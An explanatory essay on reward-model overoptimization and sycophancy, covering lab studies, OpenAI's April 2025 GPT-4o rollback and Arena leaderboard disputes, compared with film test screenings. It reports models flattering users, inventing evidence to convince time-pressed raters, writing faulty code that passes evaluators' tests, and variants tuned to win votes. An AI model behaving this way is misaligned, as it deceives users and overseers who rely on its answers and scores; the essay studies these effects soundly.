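In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far they could optimize a language model before its answers got worse. Having people rate every version would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

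They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. Two formulas describe the change in the gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

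Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimization has moved the answers. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. A larger proxy has a smaller β. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Change in gold score |
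|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | +0.80 |
| 150 | 2 | +1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | +1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | +1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | +0.80 |

In this example, choosing the best of six answers gives almost two-thirds of the largest possible gain. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the earlier example of choosing scripts, merit never fell, because the errors were independent of merit and followed a bell curve, so a fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxy's unreliable scoring of answers that differ from anything in its training data. Training the proxy on more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it did little better than guessing. Penalizing drift from the starting model did no more than stopping training early would. At the same distance d, the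 gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although this may depend on the training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on the comparisons, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold scores. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

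The 2022 experiments did not establish how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, compared with six billion in 2022. It supplied up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

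where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. If log M is the smaller, letting the model drift further gains nothing and risks over-optimization. Extra data also brings quickly diminishing returns. When data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to the script example.

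The closest film counterparts to a reward model are the script reader who guesses what moviegoers will like and the automated script scorer. A test screening has no reward model, because the viewers fill in the cards themselves.

Raters also make mistakes. Aouad and colleagues simulated random mistakes by having the gold model sometimes prefer the worse answer, and their formula still fitted well. But people can also err in a consistent direction, for example by choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. According to the 2022 paper, its gold model cannot measure such errors.

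### When raters like agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots trained with human feedback. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. No single feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer by more than about six percentage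 points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favored truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues next optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. When they used each version to pick the best of many answers, the ordinary version picked less truthful answers than the second, so the reward model could evidently reward truthful answers more than it normally did.

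An answer can agree with the user without pandering, because the user may be right. So Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge the user's claims as well as the answers. For HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, they calculated the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

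| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fits the Community Alignment data, but it fits the Chatbot Arena data less well. Among the claims they list for Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement is strongest where the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter.

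The raters may explain the difference. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF used paid workers who imagined that they had written the requests, and Community Alignment, which was built to study differences in values, recruited people in five countries. Someone who has described their own quarrel has the most to gain from hearing that they were right. But the collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the raters.

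Even a weak preference can have a large effect, because strong optimization magnifies it.

Automated judges can also make models more sycophantic. In the same paper, the researchers selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained copies of a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing them had increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result shows that a badly chosen rubric can encourage sycophancy, not that rubrics usually do.

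Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, increasing inappropriate agreement by seven points across 14 models.

#### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage that makes models sycophantic. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. The table shows the average results for the three models, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

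| Test | Pretrained | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters the user or avoids hard advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. For OLMo 3, siding with the user's opinion rose by almost 12 points during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which came after preference training.

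This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but weaker evidence that raters' preferences played no part. As with the loss of variety, OLMo 3 could have learned sycophancy from the models that wrote its supervised examples, which may have learned it from raters. Yang and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to developers' choice of training data, which is compatible with this explanation.

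#### What flattery does to the person rating it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who receive flattering advice. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel that an online community had judged to be their fault. They read AI advice that either took their side or agreed with the community. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

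| Effect of sycophantic advice, compared with the other advice | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +9% | +9% |

People in both experiments also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to apologize.

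In the imagined quarrels, the change in judgment can reasonably be called a mistake, because it moved participants away from the community's verdict. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel blameless. Because the experiments compared flattering advice with critical advice, the results also don't show how much the flattery raised people's opinion of themselves and how much the criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so they demonstrated the incentive for sycophancy but not its effect on training.

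Filmmakers can pander in this way too. Preview audiences for *Little Shop of Horrors* wanted the couple to live, and the filmmakers gave up their intended ending. But those viewers were right about what they would enjoy, and enjoyment is much of what a musical is for. People who ask for advice about a quarrel may enjoy hearing that they did nothing wrong, but they also need to know if they did something wrong.

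### When raters cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers under time pressure. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after preference training.

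| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were hardly more correct, but the wrong ones were more convincing. It argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. In a pilot study of the programming task, people had relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The trained model then produced faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its code was harder to read.

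Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the question-answering findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the original code cut the passages so short that, in 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model had too little text to work out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

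Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The cuts therefore explain most of why accuracy did not improve in the original experiment, but some of the original result depended on the older model or the way it answered.

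This failed replication covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, although their paper doesn't mention it. In the programming task, the code also cut about a third of the prompts. That weakens the programming result but doesn't overturn it, because evaluators did accept more faulty programs.

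Together, the two papers suggest that a model learns to sound right when it cannot find the answer and its judge cannot check it. They no longer support the broader claim that ordinary preference training teaches a model to sound right even when the model and the judge have the information they need.

A rater can be wrong about a fact, and the mistake then counts as approval in the score. Test screenings have hardly any counterpart to this, because a viewer cannot be wrong about having enjoyed an ending, though they may misjudge why or whether they will still like it in ten years. The nearest film case is a drama based on real events, where a test audience might believe an invented scene. But the question on the preview card is whether they liked the film, and they can answer that correctly without knowing the history.

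### Writing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles revising a film for test audiences. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write for customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

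GPT-4o-mini took the place of people in the training, playing an audience of 20 based on a short biography of each member. The members included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each simulated member read two texts about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the texts.

El and Zou used these reactions in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on whichever text the majority chose. Text feedback did the same, but also trained the model to predict what each audience member had written, which is a little like using a focus group as well as the preview cards. On average, the model's text received somewhat more approval after training with text feedback.

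Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the finished texts against their sources. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive marketing, and campaign statements and posts for numbers that were not in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before | Texts with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
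| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where about 49 of the 1,024 contained invented numbers after training, compared with 17 before. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. In sales, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Llama's posts, however, became more popular while invented numbers became rarer, so winning approval did not require inventing more numbers.

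The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, so pairing them makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The percentage increases also start from small numbers, and Llama's 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024.

There were far too few extra deceptive pitches to explain why the audience preferred Llama's trained pitches. Even if each one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's posts, it would account for at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. Unless the checks missed many false claims, most of the gain must have come from something else. The added falsehoods look more like a by-product of learning a livelier, more specific style. El and Zou could test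 this by having the audience choose between versions of the same text with and without the false detail.

#### Changing the audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more approval. Across both models and training methods, deceptive marketing rose by an average of 18 percent and populist language in campaign statements by 19 percent. But the frequency of invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. Reactions to the film *The Magnificent Ambersons* also depended greatly on who was in the audience.

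The researchers also checked one result with 38 real people, who compared pairs of pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. The customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini had preferred it at nearly the same overall rate, 55.9 percent. The statistical test overstates the certainty of the human result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people judging the same set of 49 products.

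This check makes it less likely that the gain in sales came from the simulated audience misjudging people's tastes. El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media, where GPT-4o-mini may have favored writing that resembled its own.

The human participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't buy anything or find out whether the description was true. A real customer can return a watch case that isn't silicone after all. El and Zou suggest repeating the training with real people, who could use their own knowledge to reject some of the false claims.

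## What happened in deployed chatbots

Developers of deployed chatbots learn from millions of real users, but they choose what to disclose and usually change several things at once, whereas laboratory researchers studying sycophancy can change one thing at a time. The best-documented deployed case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The April 2025 update

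GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

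The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.82. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.83 to 0.79, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

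OpenAI engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version and comparing their behavior with that of other users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees interviewed for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

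OpenAI had used its users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to choose between versions. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so their good results partly reflected what training had already rewarded. The offline tests, which use prepared sets of prompts, also looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

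The most independent check came from staff who talk to each model before release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

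OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

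The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so flattery can build up over several updates without a large increase in any single test.

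#### Compared with a test screening

As in some of the film cases, the test score rose and managers overruled people who knew the work well. Glenn Close fought the new ending of *Fatal Attraction* and lost, but the public then agreed with the test audience. With ChatGPT, the public reaction contradicted the test results within two days.

One possible reason is that the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users rather than typical ones. The company has not published the A/B figures, so the average user may have liked HH. Another is that users tire of praise. They rate one answer at a time, and the tenth compliment may annoy someone who enjoyed the first. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Film tests have less of this problem because most ticket buyers,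 like the test audience, see a film once.

OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This should help only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than use. HH had also done well at getting users to return daily, which takes longer to observe than a thumbs-up, but users can return for the flattery.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced it to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI writes more cautiously that user feedback probably amplified the shift and that memory made it worse in some cases. The company could separate these causes by retraining the model without the new reward and comparing the two versions, but it doesn't report such an experiment in either of its accounts.

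#### The new release rules

Before April 2025, the tests that could stop an OpenAI launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff also tested for problems such as hallucination (invented facts), but mainly to track progress. OpenAI then announced that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a release. Staff could block one based on their own judgment or imperfect measurements, even if the A/B test looked good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to have volunteers try some models and comment on them before launch.

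The rule makes expert testers' unease a formal part of the launch decision. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often that unease leads managers to block a launch, because blocked launches may never become public.

### Users who missed the older model

OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. A few months later, in August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users protested that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

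These protests make it hard to say that the audience had simply been wrong. A lonely person can judge whether a chatbot feels like company, just as a viewer can judge whether a film is enjoyable, but neither a thumbs-up nor a protest shows whether that company is good for the person. The people who complained in April and those who complained in August were probably different groups, and both had chosen to speak up, so their complaints don't show what most users wanted.

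There were serious reasons to change the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that happened throughout the spring and summer. These cases also don't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

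OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied the link between use and well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 other people to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who were already unhappy may have used ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does make use a doubtful measure of benefit. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended tracking whether people return, saying it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Her argument is more convincing for people who want help with a task, such as a spreadsheet, than for people who want companionship.

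By late November 2025, ChatGPT users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This helps when users' tastes really differ, as showing two audiences different endings would. But constant agreement may do the most harm to the people who choose it. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

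#### Whether sycophancy has fallen

The best outside evidence of improvement concerns people in distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Their comparison does not measure everyday flattery or provide a rate for the models people use in December 2026.

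Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany major models. To show whether sycophancy is rising or falling, a developer would have to run the same sycophancy test on each new model, with conversations like those its users have. A falling rate of sycophancy would be weaker evidence of improvement if the developer had trained the models to pass that test.

In 2025, OpenAI planned to change how it collected and weighted users' ratings, and to give users more ways to provide feedback. It did not say it would stop training on the ratings. Only the developers of current commercial models know how much weight such ratings have in training.

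### Ranking chatbots by public vote

Developers also compete in public for users' approval on Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer or a tie.

A simple win rate would favor a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that underlies reward models, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. A computer finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. The ratings follow the convention used in chess:

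P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52 percent.

#### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes and 243 models. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

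Choosing the highest-rated of many versions inflates its rating, just as choosing the highest-graded script inflates its grade. With 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance typically moves the win rate by 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. The table shows how much luck would raise the best score, on average, if all the versions were equally good and nobody voted for a tie.

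| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same small model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher-scoring copy.

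The two sides disagree widely about the size of the advantage. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and says the gain fades as new votes arrive.

Much of the disagreement arises because Arena's estimate counts only luck, while the simulation assumes that the versions also differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart. One pair is little evidence, but it makes a gain of 50 points from twenty versions plausible, while a gain of 100 from ten looks too high.

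New votes remove the part of the chosen version's lead that was due to luck, but not the part due to voters preferring it. Arena sees choosing the preferred version as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. That follows if the most popular version is the best. If votes are only a proxy for quality, private testing also makes it easier to tailor a model to the voters. The programmer Willison objected that hiding the other versions' scores rewards this tailoring and conceals how well a company's models usually do.

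Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the requests that visitors typed. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that a language model judges that test, so the result does not show a gain in human votes. The model had learned to do better on requests like Arena's, but nobody measured its rating on the site.

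Another dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected that open models received 40.9 percent of the votes, not 8.8 percent. The paper's figure of about 9 percent covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7 percent separately for models with downloadable weights, for a total of nearly 39 percent.

#### The Llama 4 version made for voters

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, in an announcement that Willison quotes. That version ranked second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that score differences between models are often marginal.

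Arena's operators released more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference. In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental" and that no rule specifically forbade custom versions. Meta also denied training on test questions.

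Voters did prefer those answers, but the ranking was misleading because it was for a different model from the one on offer, as if a studio had advertised a film with the test score of another cut.

#### Votes for length and cheerfulness

Arena's researchers had already tried to separate style from content in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that predicts each vote:

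P(A beats B) = σ(b(A) − b(B) + g × z)

Here b is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the effect of style on votes. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

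Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The same correction moved the experimental Llama 4 from second place to fifth.

Arena later added emojis and tone to its ranking correction, using a language model to classify how cheerful each answer was. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead in rating. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The experimental Llama 4 dropped in the corrected ranking.

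These corrections may remove some real quality along with the style. A longer answer can be better because it explains more, and the best models may also be cheerful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomized trials. The clearest test would be to show people the same content in a short and a long version, or in a neutral and a cheerful one, and count the votes.

### Arena's rules in 2026

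Arena still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit and does not require publication of every score. Arena does label a rating preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. The policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem directly by requiring developers who make a model available early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public release will be identical. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ.

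In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers, including companies it ranks. It reported annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Critics saw a similar conflict of interest at National Research Group. But Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work.

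Arena also relies less on votes than it used to. In July 2026 it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, according to its *Product Changelog*. Later that month it introduced rankings by reward models based on millions of users' preferences. These rankings are cheaper than collecting new votes, but a developer that optimized a chatbot to score well on them could exploit the reward models' errors as well as the voters' tastes.

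For agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, Arena records what users do, such as whether they download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. In October it added an index that tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims of having finished a task, but not flattery.

Measures of behavior can mislead too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score for how well an agent responds to correction. Until September, the score counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and an agent that got everything right earned none.

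## Safeguards in film and their counterparts in model training

Since its April 2025 rollback, OpenAI has allowed staff to block a model even if it does well in its A/B test. Some film contracts similarly let directors override a test-screening score. Filmmakers also have less formal safeguards, such as asking candid colleagues for criticism or noticing when an audience laughs. Each safeguard has a counterpart in model training, though some are only loosely alike.

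### Final cut and the right to a preview

Whoever has final cut, whether the director, a producer or an executive, decides which version of a film reaches the public. The standard agreement of the Directors Guild of America (DGA), the directors' union, does not give every member final cut, but it does give them time to finish their own version.

The director of a cinema film has ten weeks to prepare this version, the director's cut, or one day of editing for every two days of scheduled shooting, whichever is longer. Nobody else may re-edit the film during that time. The director can then request a preview before a public audience or, if the producer prefers, a private audience of at least 100 people, not counting relatives and employees. Afterwards the person with final cut, whom the director's contract must name, can still change the film. In Britain, Directors UK's *Creative Rights Minimum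 Terms for Feature Film* include at least one public preview of the director's version on any film with a budget above £5 million.

These rules ensure that the director's version is tested, but not that it is released. They still help a director whose version tests well, because a studio that wants a different cut then has to argue against a good score.

People with final cut sometimes overrule a test-audience score and turn out to be right. In 1939 a test audience complained that "Over the Rainbow" slowed down *The Wizard of Oz*, and the studio kept the song, according to Den of Geek's *51 Movies And How They Were Affected by Test Screenings*. People retell this story because the song became famous. Nobody has a list of every time a filmmaker ignored a test audience, so we can't say how often that was the right decision.

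Giving a director final cut can lose a studio money. Bong Joon Ho had final cut on Warner Bros.' *Mickey 17* (2025), a science fiction satire that cost $118 million to make and $80 million to market but took only $133 million at the box office, according to Dark Horizons' *Bong Joon Ho Owns “Mickey 17” Creative Issues*. In TheWrap's *Cannes Day 4*, Bong says that the studio did not force anything on him and that the film's good and bad parts all "came from me".

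Reports conflict on whether test audiences preferred a different cut of *Mickey 17* to Bong's. World of Reel relayed a report that Warner Bros. had made its own version and that it tested ten points higher than Bong's. Ruimy (2025), in *Bong Joon-Ho Insists His Version of 'Mickey 17' Tested Higher*, cited a source who knew about the dispute and said Bong's version tested higher.

Even if the studio's version did test higher, Bong's final cut probably accounts for only part of the loss. If Warner Bros. kept 55 percent of ticket sales, the share that Eliashberg and colleagues assumed for American cinemas, it needed about $360 million in sales to cover its costs. The studio's version would have had to sell 2.7 times as many tickets as Bong's to break even in cinemas.

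The second film, *Joker: Folie à Deux* (2024), had no ordinary test screenings. ComingSoon's *Joker 2* quotes a Hollywood Reporter article saying that the studio relied on showings for friends and family. Michael De Luca and Pam Abdy, who ran the film division, were thrilled with the cut they saw. David Zaslav, the parent company's chief executive, had strong doubts, and De Luca has privately admitted that Zaslav was right. Moviegoers polled on opening night gave the film a D, according to Michigan Public (2024). The first *Joker* had earned $1.1 billion. The sequel earned $207 million and lost the studio nearly $200 million, according to Ruimy's *Warner Bros. Film Chiefs Defend ‘Joker’* (2026).

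Todd Phillips, the director, reportedly had final cut on the sequel, so he could have ignored a bad score, but without a test he had no score to consider. *Editors vs. Viewers*, an article for film editors, explains that friends and relatives are poor substitutes for strangers because personal ties get in the way of harsh criticism. This is presumably why the DGA does not count relatives towards its preview audience of 100.

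#### Limits on drift and human release decisions

In preference training, the penalty for drifting from the reference model limits how far optimizing for a score can change the model, much as a director's final cut limits how far audience scores can change a film. But a director can choose which changes to accept, while the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. It also preserves the reference model's faults. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began, so the penalty would have preserved it.

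The penalty doesn't reliably protect variety either. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 result by GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that with common choices of reward and penalty, the best solution can itself be concentrated on a few answers. A theorem that Skobelev and colleagues proved for their own experiments suggests how strict a limit would have to be. For any two models,

|C(p) − C(p_ref)| ≤ √D

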